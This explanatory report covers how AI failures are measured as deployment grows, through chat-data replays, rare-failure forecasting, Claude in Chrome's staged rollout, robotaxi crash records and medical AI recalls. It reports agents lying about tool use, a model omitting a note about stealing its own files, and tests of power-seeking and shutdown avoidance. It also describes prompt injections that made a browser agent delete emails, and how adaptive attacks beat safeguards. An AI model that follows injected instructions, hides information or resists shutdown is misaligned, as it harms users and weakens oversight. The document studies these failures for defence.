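Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat conversations, though two to three years old, revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. But errors for six failures connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the long, tool-heavy work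 in which agents fail.

An airline is better placed than an outside auditor because it has its own customers' conversations. If its customers' privacy terms allow it, the airline could replay last month's refund requests with a supplier's new model before accepting the update. It should also replay them with the current model, so that errors in its copy of the refund system affect both results.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

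OpenAI estimates that its replays can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer ones, a developer can generate many answers to the same request, because a request may have a small chance of causing a failure even if the first answer is fine. A hundred answers give a rough estimate of that chance.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast the worst request in a much larger deployment. They convert each request's failure probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p). Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores,

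ln(share of requests scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

where a and b are constants. The team fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to rarer requests.

Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter when the requests become ten times rarer. If the trend continues, the next exponents are −2.25 and −1.69. One request in 10,000 would then have at least a 0.56% chance of causing a failure, and one in 100,000 at least a 2% chance. A developer could make this forecast from 1,000 requests without seeing any request that usually fails.

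Requests that each look safe can together make a failure likely. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. The method can estimate this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst request.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were. Some misses were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter because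 they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The results were better in a less hostile test. The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions for jobs in areas such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or avoid being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made a bad answer more likely than not. Answering multiple-choice questions is much simpler than doing a job, so an agent could be harder to forecast.

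The largest deployments in these experiments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test. A company that tests 1,000 requests and then serves 100 million a day would have to extrapolate a hundred times further on the first day alone. The forecast also depends on just ten requests, so one unusual request can change it a lot.

*Importance sampling* is another way to measure a rare failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. Researchers sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer 10% of the time and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to give it, the estimate for the original is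 one in a million. Researchers might need only dozens of samples, instead of millions, to see that answer several times. They still need a request that can trigger the failure, and the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original.

### Failures that old conversations can't reveal

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Even a failure at OpenAI's limit of one in 200,000 would happen 500 times a day in a system that handles 100 million messages daily. A new failure is also harder to recognise when the replay contains only one or two examples of it.

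A larger sample won't help if people start using the system differently. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and point out that attackers can adapt to a model. Williams and colleagues warn that new tools, world events and seasonal habits can change what people ask. Their forecasts still worked despite the changes between releases in the GPT-5 series, but those models had broadly similar uses.

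A more capable model may attract requests that users didn't bother to make before. If an airline lets its refund assistant rebook hotels, last month's conversations will contain no hotel bookings to test it on. The airline could write test cases, but it would have to release the feature to a small group of customers to learn what they ask for.

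## A browser agent tested and repaired over a year of limited release

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude models read web pages, click links and fill in forms, using accounts the user is logged in to. Anthropic gave it to 1,000 people in August 2025, repaired it while expanding access, and made it generally available to paying customers a year later. Most of the repairs Anthropic has described concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes.

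Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) explains that the company wanted a pilot because its staff couldn't reproduce all the requests people make, the sites they visit or the ways malicious content appears on those sites, and because attackers keep inventing new methods.

### How access and autonomy grew

The first users came from a waiting list of subscribers to Max, one of the more expensive Claude plans. Anthropic wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browser and whose work wasn't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked financial, adult and piracy sites, and let users decide which other sites Claude could open. Claude asked permission before high-risk actions such as publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data, although users could opt in to an experimental "autonomous mode" with fewer checks.

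The table shows the later steps, using dates from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) and the company's announcements.

| Date | Who had access | Who approved actions |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | The user, for high-risk actions |
| September 16, 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | The user, for high-risk actions |
| September 29, 2025 | Everyone on the Max waiting list | The user, for high-risk actions |
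| November 24, 2025 | All Max subscribers (beta) | The user, who could approve a whole plan at once |
| December 18, 2025 | All paid plans (beta) | The user, who could approve a whole plan at once |
| August 2026 | All paid plans (general availability) | Software, unless the user chose otherwise |

Most of these steps also brought a new model or ability. Anthropic changed the default model twice in the first two months, let Claude work across several tabs in September and added scheduled tasks in November. Its findings from the first 1,000 users therefore applied only partly to the version that all Max subscribers received.

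Anthropic was slower to reduce the user's role. From November, a user could approve a plan and let Claude finish the task alone. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says the plan lists the sites Claude will use, and that Claude still asks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Automatic approval came in 2026. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes it as a separate check that compares each consequential action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. If the check keeps blocking Claude, the extension goes back to asking the user about each step.

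Automatic approval began as an option and became the default in the extension's main panel at general availability. Anthropic had opened the extension to all paying customers about eight months before it handed most approvals to software. Users can still approve actions themselves, or skip approvals, in which case neither they nor the software checks the actions.

Anthropic shortened the list of blocked sites. An October 2026 version of its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still lists adult and piracy sites as blocked, but Claude can now open financial sites if the user agrees. The rules on purchases are less clear, because the permissions guide prohibits them in every mode, while the announcement of the new side panel says Claude asks before making one.

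Anthropic's *Claude* page in the Chrome Web Store listed 12 million users at the end of July 2026, before general availability. The final step therefore changed how much Claude could do by itself more than how many people could use it.

### One agent, three tests

Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, Claude deleted a user's emails without asking. All the tests used autonomous mode, so they don't measure how many attacks a user would have stopped by refusing permission. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

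For the November release, Anthropic used an automated attacker that adapted its approach and had 100 attempts at each web environment. With improved safeguards, the attack success rate was 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's newest model, and 2.4% for Haiku 4.5, which had become the extension's default in October.

Anthropic used different attacks for the 11.2% and 1.4% figures and counted them differently, so the two figures don't show that the extension became eight times safer in three months. Comparing results for one model with the same safeguards better shows how much they depend on the test. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards again in February and August 2026.

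| Test | Opus 4.5 without safeguards | Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| August 2026 | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The agent looked nearly safe in February and failed against one attack in six in August. Some test conditions also changed. Opus 4.5 used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) in August but not in the other two tests. When Anthropic tried both settings in February, though, extended thinking raised the attack success rate without safeguards only from 5.1% to 6.4%. The grading also changed, but that can't explain the increase. Anthropic warned that the language model that graded the November test sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, which would make the November rate too high.

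The main difference was probably the attacks. The August test used attacks from red-teamers, people paid to break into systems. Anthropic had introduced what appears to be the same test earlier in 2026, after its automated attacker had almost stopped succeeding against Opus 4.8. The red-teamers looked for attacks that worked on Opus 4.7, and the company selected 129 web environments containing them. Attacks chosen this way are likely to get past older defences, so 16.7% overstates the risk from a typical attack in November 2025, although skilled people could do more to the same agent than the 1.4% figure suggested.

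The same thing happened in tests where Claude controls a whole computer screen. In November, one automated attacker had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. In February, a stronger version of the attacker succeeded 28% of the time with a single attempt, and at least once in 79% of scenarios with 200 attempts.

### Progress on the harder test

Comparisons within the August test are more reliable because the attacks are the same. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5 with the newest safeguards, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. The company checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. The drop from 16.7% to 0.3% or less is a large improvement, even if the exact percentages are a poor measure of everyday risk.

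The test could make the new models look safer than they are. Its attacks were developed against Opus 4.7 and may miss weaknesses that only a newer model has, as Anthropic acknowledged when it used them on Opus 4.8. The test also has only 129 scenarios. No attack succeeded in any of them with Opus 5, but by the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also held a week-long contest in which experts attacked the model without the product's extra safeguards. A similar programme for Opus 5 was still in preparation when the model came out in July.

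An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, so the success rate per attempt can also be misleading. In the coding tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. But the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them. Safeguards reduced this to four scenarios. Because the user needs the agent to resist every attempt, a more useful measure of the attacker's success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

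These tests favour attackers in some ways. The automated attacker can practise on the test scenarios, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know a particular user's setup and risks detection with every attempt. The test rates therefore can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary browsing.

They also cover only some of the ways to misuse the extension. In July, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* that security researchers could still hijack Claude in Chrome after several warnings to Anthropic. Even a model that perfectly resists hostile web pages may be at risk from faults in the software around it.

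### Better models or better safeguards

When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. The first safeguard, a probe, scans web content before Claude acts on it. If the probe detects a likely attack, it warns Claude to be suspicious and, if necessary, to check with the user. The second safeguard, the check behind automatic approval, examines what Claude is about to do.

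In November 2025, safeguards contributed most of the improvement. With the original safeguards, replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 lowered the attack success rate from 10.7% to 7.6%, while keeping Sonnet 4 and improving the safeguards lowered it to 2.0%. Doing both lowered it to 1.4%.

By July 2026, either could make a large difference. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in the 129 browser environments, with extended thinking on.

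| Model | Without safeguards | With probes and the check on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 0% |

Without safeguards, Opus 5 resisted far more attacks than Opus 4.8, so its training must have improved. Mythos 5 depended almost entirely on the safeguards, although it is one of the company's most capable models. General capability evidently doesn't by itself make a model resistant to prompt injection, and a deployer who switched to a more capable model without these safeguards could get a less secure agent.

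Anthropic argues that the two safeguards fail independently, because one examines incoming content and the other examines outgoing actions. If each independently missed 5% of attacks, 0.25% would get past both. The results are consistent with independence but don't prove it. Too few attacks succeeded to tell whether the safeguards' misses coincide, as failures often did in the experiments with separately written programs.

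The choice of model also matters, even with safeguards. When Anthropic first used the 129 environments, with an earlier set of safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 23.6% of the time against Sonnet 4.6. The red-teamers' attacks were much stronger than the original 123 cases, so the extension could have improved even though the Sonnet 4.6 rate equals the pilot's rate without safeguards.

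### Whether repairs stop new attacks

A patch that stops only the attack that prompted it gives little protection, because attackers can change their approach. Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Rapid Response* using jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get answers that a model's developer has forbidden. They showed each defence one example of every type of attack, then measured how well it stopped other attacks. The best method retrained a filter on automatically generated variations of the examples. It cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of unfamiliar attacks by a factor of more than 15.

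Both results are good, but if an attack originally succeeded half the time, a 240-fold reduction would leave a success rate of 0.2%, while a 15-fold reduction would leave 3.3%. An attacker who switched to an unfamiliar method would then succeed 16 times as often.

The November safeguards in Claude in Chrome reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 almost sixfold in the test Anthropic ran at the time, but only from 17.6% to 16.7% on later attacks in August. The red-teamers deliberately looked for gaps in a later model, so this isn't a controlled experiment like the one by Peng and colleagues, but it is closer to what a deployer faces, since real attackers look for gaps too. Anthropic repeatedly warns in its safety reports against relying on a fixed set of known attacks, and cites *The attacker moves second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on how stronger adaptive attacks get past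 defences.

A new version can also get worse in one area while improving in another. In browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of attempts against Opus 4.7 and 31.5% against its successor, Opus 4.8. But the success rate rose from 2.3% to 7.0% in the coding tests and from 0.5% to 7.1% in the tests with a whole computer screen. With Opus 5, these two rates fell to about 0.5%, although Anthropic may have used a different attacker for some of the tests.

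Repairs can have side effects outside security as well. While testing early versions of Opus 4.5 in simulated environments, Anthropic found two cases in which the model left out information it should have reported. In one, it didn't mention a fictional note from an earlier copy of itself about how to steal the model's files. After examining the model's training data and internal activity, the company concluded that the omissions were probably a side effect of measures against prompt injection. Training the model to ignore suspicious text may also have taught it not to mention that text.

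Developers sometimes accept weaker protection in exchange for fewer false alarms. With the safeguards Anthropic introduced in February 2026, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, but there were 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. The company defended part of the regression in Opus 4.8 in the same way. This can be sensible, because users who see constant false alarms may start approving everything or turn the checks off. But a deployer who sees only the attack success rate can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

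### What the pilot contributed

Anthropic planned to use the pilot to find new attacks, improve its safeguards and learn what kind of control users wanted. Its library of attacks includes examples from monitoring real use, automated attackers and outside red-teamers. The company hasn't said how many came from each source or how much each contributed to the improvement. It could probably have made many of the same repairs without outside users by paying red-teamers earlier.

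Real use was probably more important for reducing false alarms than for stopping attacks. Red-teamers can supply thousands of attacks, but they can't easily reproduce the variety of harmless pages that a safeguard might flag by mistake. The 15-fold reduction is also one of the few results from live use that Anthropic has published.

Anthropic's announcements and safety reports don't give a rate of attempted or successful attacks on real users at any stage, or a rate of ordinary mistakes by Claude, such as clicking the wrong button or entering the wrong date. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the extension became more reliable in everyday use during the year. The Chrome Web Store showed an average rating of 2.7 out of 5 from about 1,400 ratings in July 2026, but people leave poor ratings for many reasons, including price.

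Even a published rate from the pilot would have been hard to interpret. Suppose one user in 1,000 encounters an attack each month. In three months, the 1,000 pilot users would have encountered about three attacks, and at a success rate of 11.2%, there would have been a 70% chance that all three failed. Twelve million users would encounter 12,000 attacks a month, and about 36 of those would succeed even at a success rate of 0.3%. Attackers also have more reason to target a product with millions of users.

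### Willison's objection

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objected on the day the pilot began in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025). He called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and wrote that he had trouble imagining when it would be a good idea to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. He praised Anthropic for being more open about the risks than other companies, but doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about them. Two days earlier, he had predicted that nobody could build a browser agent of this kind safely.

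Anthropic answered that the 11.2% rate applied to autonomous mode, which wasn't the default, and that a small group of trusted users would help it bring the rate much closer to zero before wider release. It also argued that browser agents were inevitable and that other companies were already building them. By November, the rate on its new test was much lower, but Anthropic still called a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk" when it opened the beta to all Max subscribers.

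The later results weaken the first part of Willison's objection. The later agent resisted nearly all of a set of professional attacks, while the earlier one failed in a ninth of simpler test cases. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, went further, but the article also noted OpenAI's view that the problem may never be fully solved. Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.2% to 16.7% in six months, so a score of 0% is a good reason to look for stronger attacks before calling the problem solved.

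Automatic approval also addresses part of his concern about users, since software now judges most individual actions. But users still have to decide where to let Claude work. In its safety guide, Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, medical information, legal documents or work accounts with sensitive company data, and recommends a separate browser profile without access to such accounts. It also tells users they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf.

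## Crash records of driverless taxis as fleets grew

Driverless taxis provide some of the best public data on how an AI system performs as its use grows. US companies must report their cars' crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Cruise and Tesla published less about their cars' mileage and crashes, so it is harder to tell how reliable the cars were when the companies expanded.

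### How Waymo expands

Waymo first maps an area in detail and tests its cars there with trained staff who can take over. Once it judges the cars ready, it gives employees rides without a driver, then opens the service to the public. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), dates the start of public service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles.

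Driverless service started small in each city. In San Francisco, the cars drove 70,000 miles in 2022, 2.5 million in 2023 and 13.5 million in 2024, all off freeways. Waymo has since connected its separate service areas around San Francisco and added airport trips, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*. Waymo's crash comparison still covers only ordinary streets in cities with little snow.

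Waymo had a short driverless record when it began to expand quickly. By the end of 2022, its cars had driven about 0.85 million miles without a driver. Teoh and colleagues found one crash in that time that someone might have reported to the police, compared with about 3.5 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have had a 13% chance of doing so well. Waymo increased its yearly driverless mileage 17-fold in 2023, a decision it had to base mostly on supervised driving, simulation and other tests. The company now presents such evidence in a "safety case", a formal argument that a version is safe enough to release.

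### How the comparison with human drivers works

Waymo counts "rider-only miles", which its cars drive without a human driver. The name is slightly misleading, because the cars often have no passenger either. The latest figures from Waymo, which run to June 2026, give 0.67 injury crashes per million rider-only miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers:

reduction = 1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 82%

Both rates include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human rate comes from police reports in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be 74%.

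Each vehicle in a crash counts separately, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. Counting each human crash only once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

In the first large comparison, Waymo's cars were in three crashes that injured someone over 7.1 million miles. techyes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023) gives a rate of 2.78 per million miles for human drivers, who would therefore have had about 20 over the same distance. The table also includes results from Fortune (2026), Waymo (2026) and CleanTechnica.

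| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | About 1 million | Too few crashes to compare | Too few crashes to compare |
| Late 2023 | 7.1 million | 85% | Too few crashes to compare |
| September 2025 | 127 million | – | 90% |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 82% | 94% |
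| June 2026 | 271 million | 82% | 95% |

### Whether reliability improved with scale

Waymo's cars were apparently much safer than human drivers early on and stayed that way. Their reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers barely changed between 7.1 million and 271 million miles.

Both rates rose, though. Waymo's went from 0.42 to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the human rate it used for comparison went from 2.78 to 3.77. Waymo's early rate was based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.09 to 1.2. Waymo also entered new cities and began adjusting the human rate for where its cars drive. These increases therefore don't show that Waymo's cars or human drivers got worse.

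Looking at one city at a time avoids part of this problem. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's injury crash rate fell between 2023 and 2024, from 0.61 to 0.14 per million miles in Phoenix and from 0.81 to 0.22 in San Francisco. This suggests that the cars improved, but the two cities had only 12 such crashes over the two years.

The improvement for serious injuries is also uncertain. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death by March 2026, and still three by June. Its cars drove another 51 million miles between those dates, over which human drivers would have had about eight such crashes. Even if Waymo's cars had become no safer, they would have had about a 50% chance of driving those miles without such a crash. The count may also rise, because Waymo can't classify a crash this way until it gets the police report.

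A steady crash rate could still reflect progress, since the cars may have had to improve to stay as safe on harder roads. But the fleet's record combines many versions of the software, so it is weak evidence of how safe the latest one is. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for a week, it would add about three crashes to a total of about 180.

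### Independent evidence

Waymo chose its own method of comparison, but peer-reviewed journals published its analyses of 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles of driving, and it releases the data so others can repeat the calculations. Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check. They read the incident descriptions that driverless car companies reported between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the 736 eligible crashes.

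Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and they ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. Earlier studies with somewhat different methods found crash reductions of 64% for Google's project and 55% for Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The study relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count.

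The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS uses 1.27. The IIHS figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland, and doesn't adjust for crashes not reported to police. Waymo's figure gives more weight to the parts of the city where Waymo's cars drive most. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by IIHS's. For all crashes in San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

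### Objections to the baseline

Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that human drivers set far too low a standard. Their crash rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". The average is still the right comparison for estimating how many crashes the taxis prevent if they replace typical drivers, but it is less useful for deciding how safe a taxi ought to be. Waymo has compared its cars in simulated conflicts with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

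CleanTechnica would prefer a comparison with new cars that have modern safety features. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re attempted this in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which used the latest human-driven vehicles as one of its baselines. Teoh and colleagues cite the study's results as consistent with their own. Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports, but the study isn't fully independent because Waymo took part in it.

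Fortune quotes another objection from David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who argued that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was safer than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The IIHS study, published five months later, is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often on average. But it couldn't match trips by time of day, because the data on human mileage don't record when trips took place.

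Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without the software driving any better. Passengers may also care more about the risk per mile they ride than per mile the car drives. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, its cars would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, and the 82% reduction would become 64%.

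Claims about deaths need the most caution. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with a one in three chance of none. At the same rate, they would be in about six over 271 million miles, a distance close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. Comparing deaths is therefore starting to become possible. But Waymo's 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, and three crashes are too few to show that deaths fell by the same percentage.

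### Cruise

Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded quickly in 2023. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars, while driverless, had three crashes in 2022 that people might have reported to the police, and 38 in 2023. Most were in San Francisco. The number could have risen because Cruise's cars were driving more, driving worse, or both. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because companies other than Waymo published little or nothing about their mileage.

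The crash descriptions don't settle the question. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's cars were or may have been the main cause of 22% of their 41 crashes, compared with 16% of 64 for Waymo. With so few crashes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably made her injuries worse. Cruise lost its California permits and stopped all driverless operation that month. Cruise later settled with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, over its failure to report the crash fully.

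A more accurate crash rate probably wouldn't have predicted this failure, because after the collision the car mishandled a situation that few cars ever face. With mileage data, regulators could still have seen whether Cruise's more common kinds of crash were becoming less frequent as it expanded. A staged rollout also works only if the people deciding on the next stage get honest reports about the last one.

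### Tesla

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat. The company later moved some monitors to a following car and then removed most of them, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. The first cars without a monitor on board began operating in January 2026.

Outsiders knew little about the earlier crashes at that point, because Tesla had blacked out the description of every one. Electrek questioned the decision to remove monitors from a fleet that already seemed to crash more often than human drivers. Companies must report minor crashes that human drivers often don't, which made Tesla look worse in this comparison, but the monitors had probably prevented some crashes, which made it look better. Tesla released the descriptions in May, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in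 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system wasn't at fault in most of them.

In July, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without human supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if that is right, the rule of three gives only an upper limit of 7.9 notable incidents per million miles, about twice the rate at which human drivers had police-reported crashes in the IIHS study. Tesla also said that the only reports were of other vehicles hitting its stationary cars, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is hard to reconcile with a crash in Houston that Electrek (2026) had reported two days earlier, in which a remote operator was driving.

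By the end of September, the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles and had 24 reported crashes, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. One crash put someone in hospital. Tesla's figures suggest that the driverless cars' crashes grew more slowly than their mileage, although Motorhead argues the opposite about robotaxis. The rate fell from about 22 crashes per million miles up to the end of July (nine crashes in roughly 400,000 miles) to about 10 in August and September (15 crashes in about 1.5 million miles). Both rates are rough because there were so few crashes.

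Whether the cars crash more often than human drivers depends on how many of the 24 crashes were serious enough for a police report. If all of them were, the rate would be 12 per million miles, about three times the human rate of 4.06. If only 22% were, as in the IIHS study, it would be 2.6, below the human rate. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025.

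The remote operators who help driverless cars can also cause crashes. Motorhead counts five crashes in which an operator was driving, and in four of these the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. In one, the operator drove over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describe no such crash. A deployer that relies on a person to take over when the software fails needs to test the two together.

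Tesla also added the new Cybercab in September. It had eight reported crashes by mid-November, four of them in driverless cars, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Most were minor, including a collision with an SUV at 0.4 mph, and the count means little without the vehicle's mileage. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists a separate petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000, speed in school zones. Faults like this, or like Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses, can go uncounted in crash data until someone is injured.

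### Why office agents have no comparable record

Mistakes are easier to measure for driverless taxis than for an airline's refund assistant. A crash usually leaves visible damage and the law requires driverless car companies to report it, whereas a refund assistant's mistakes often go unnoticed and the airline usually has no duty to report them. Crashes per mile can also be compared between people and machines, but refund requests are less uniform, since one may take a minute and another an afternoon. Most importantly, police have recorded human crashes for decades, while few companies know how often their clerks make mistakes.

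An airline could build a small baseline of its own. It could take 3,000 requests handled by clerks and 3,000 similar ones handled by the assistant, remove anything that showed who did the work, and ask reviewers to look for mistakes. If the clerks made mistakes in 2% of cases and the assistant in 1%, the reviewers would find about 60 and 30, a difference too large to be due to chance. The comparison would still miss rare mistakes, and the airline would have to repeat it after each major update.

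## Recalls and trials of medical AI after approval

Medicine is another field where outsiders can track AI systems after release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, summaries of the evidence for them and a database of recalls. These records show how soon after authorisation a manufacturer had to correct a device and what testing it had reported beforehand. They leave out how often hospitals use each device, so readers can't use them to calculate a failure rate like crashes per mile.

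The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI medical devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for monitoring medical AI. Nearly all AI devices come through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer doesn't have to test whether patients do better, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) points out.

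### Early recalls

In a recall, the manufacturer removes a device from use or corrects it, sometimes with a software update. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the recall database as it stood in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 involved wrong diagnoses or measurements and 44 involved delays or lost functions. Manufacturers had not yet resolved 108 of the recalls, including 20 that were more than three years old.

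Manufacturers issued 79 of the recalls (43%) within 12 months of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. These figures count recalls rather than devices, so a notice that covers three devices counts as three recalls. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference because many AI devices are new. If a device was cleared in late 2023, any recall by November 2024 would have come within 12 months of clearance.

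Lee and colleagues also report recall rates that allow for how long each device had been on sale: 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. First recalls therefore fell from 3.4% of devices in the first year to about 1.6% a year over the next two, and then to about 0.9% a year. This fits the theory that the most frequent faults appear first, although devices that have been on sale for five years may also differ from newer ones.

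### The link with missing validation

Lee and colleagues found that devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They counted both tests on stored patient data and trials on new patients as validation. They adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

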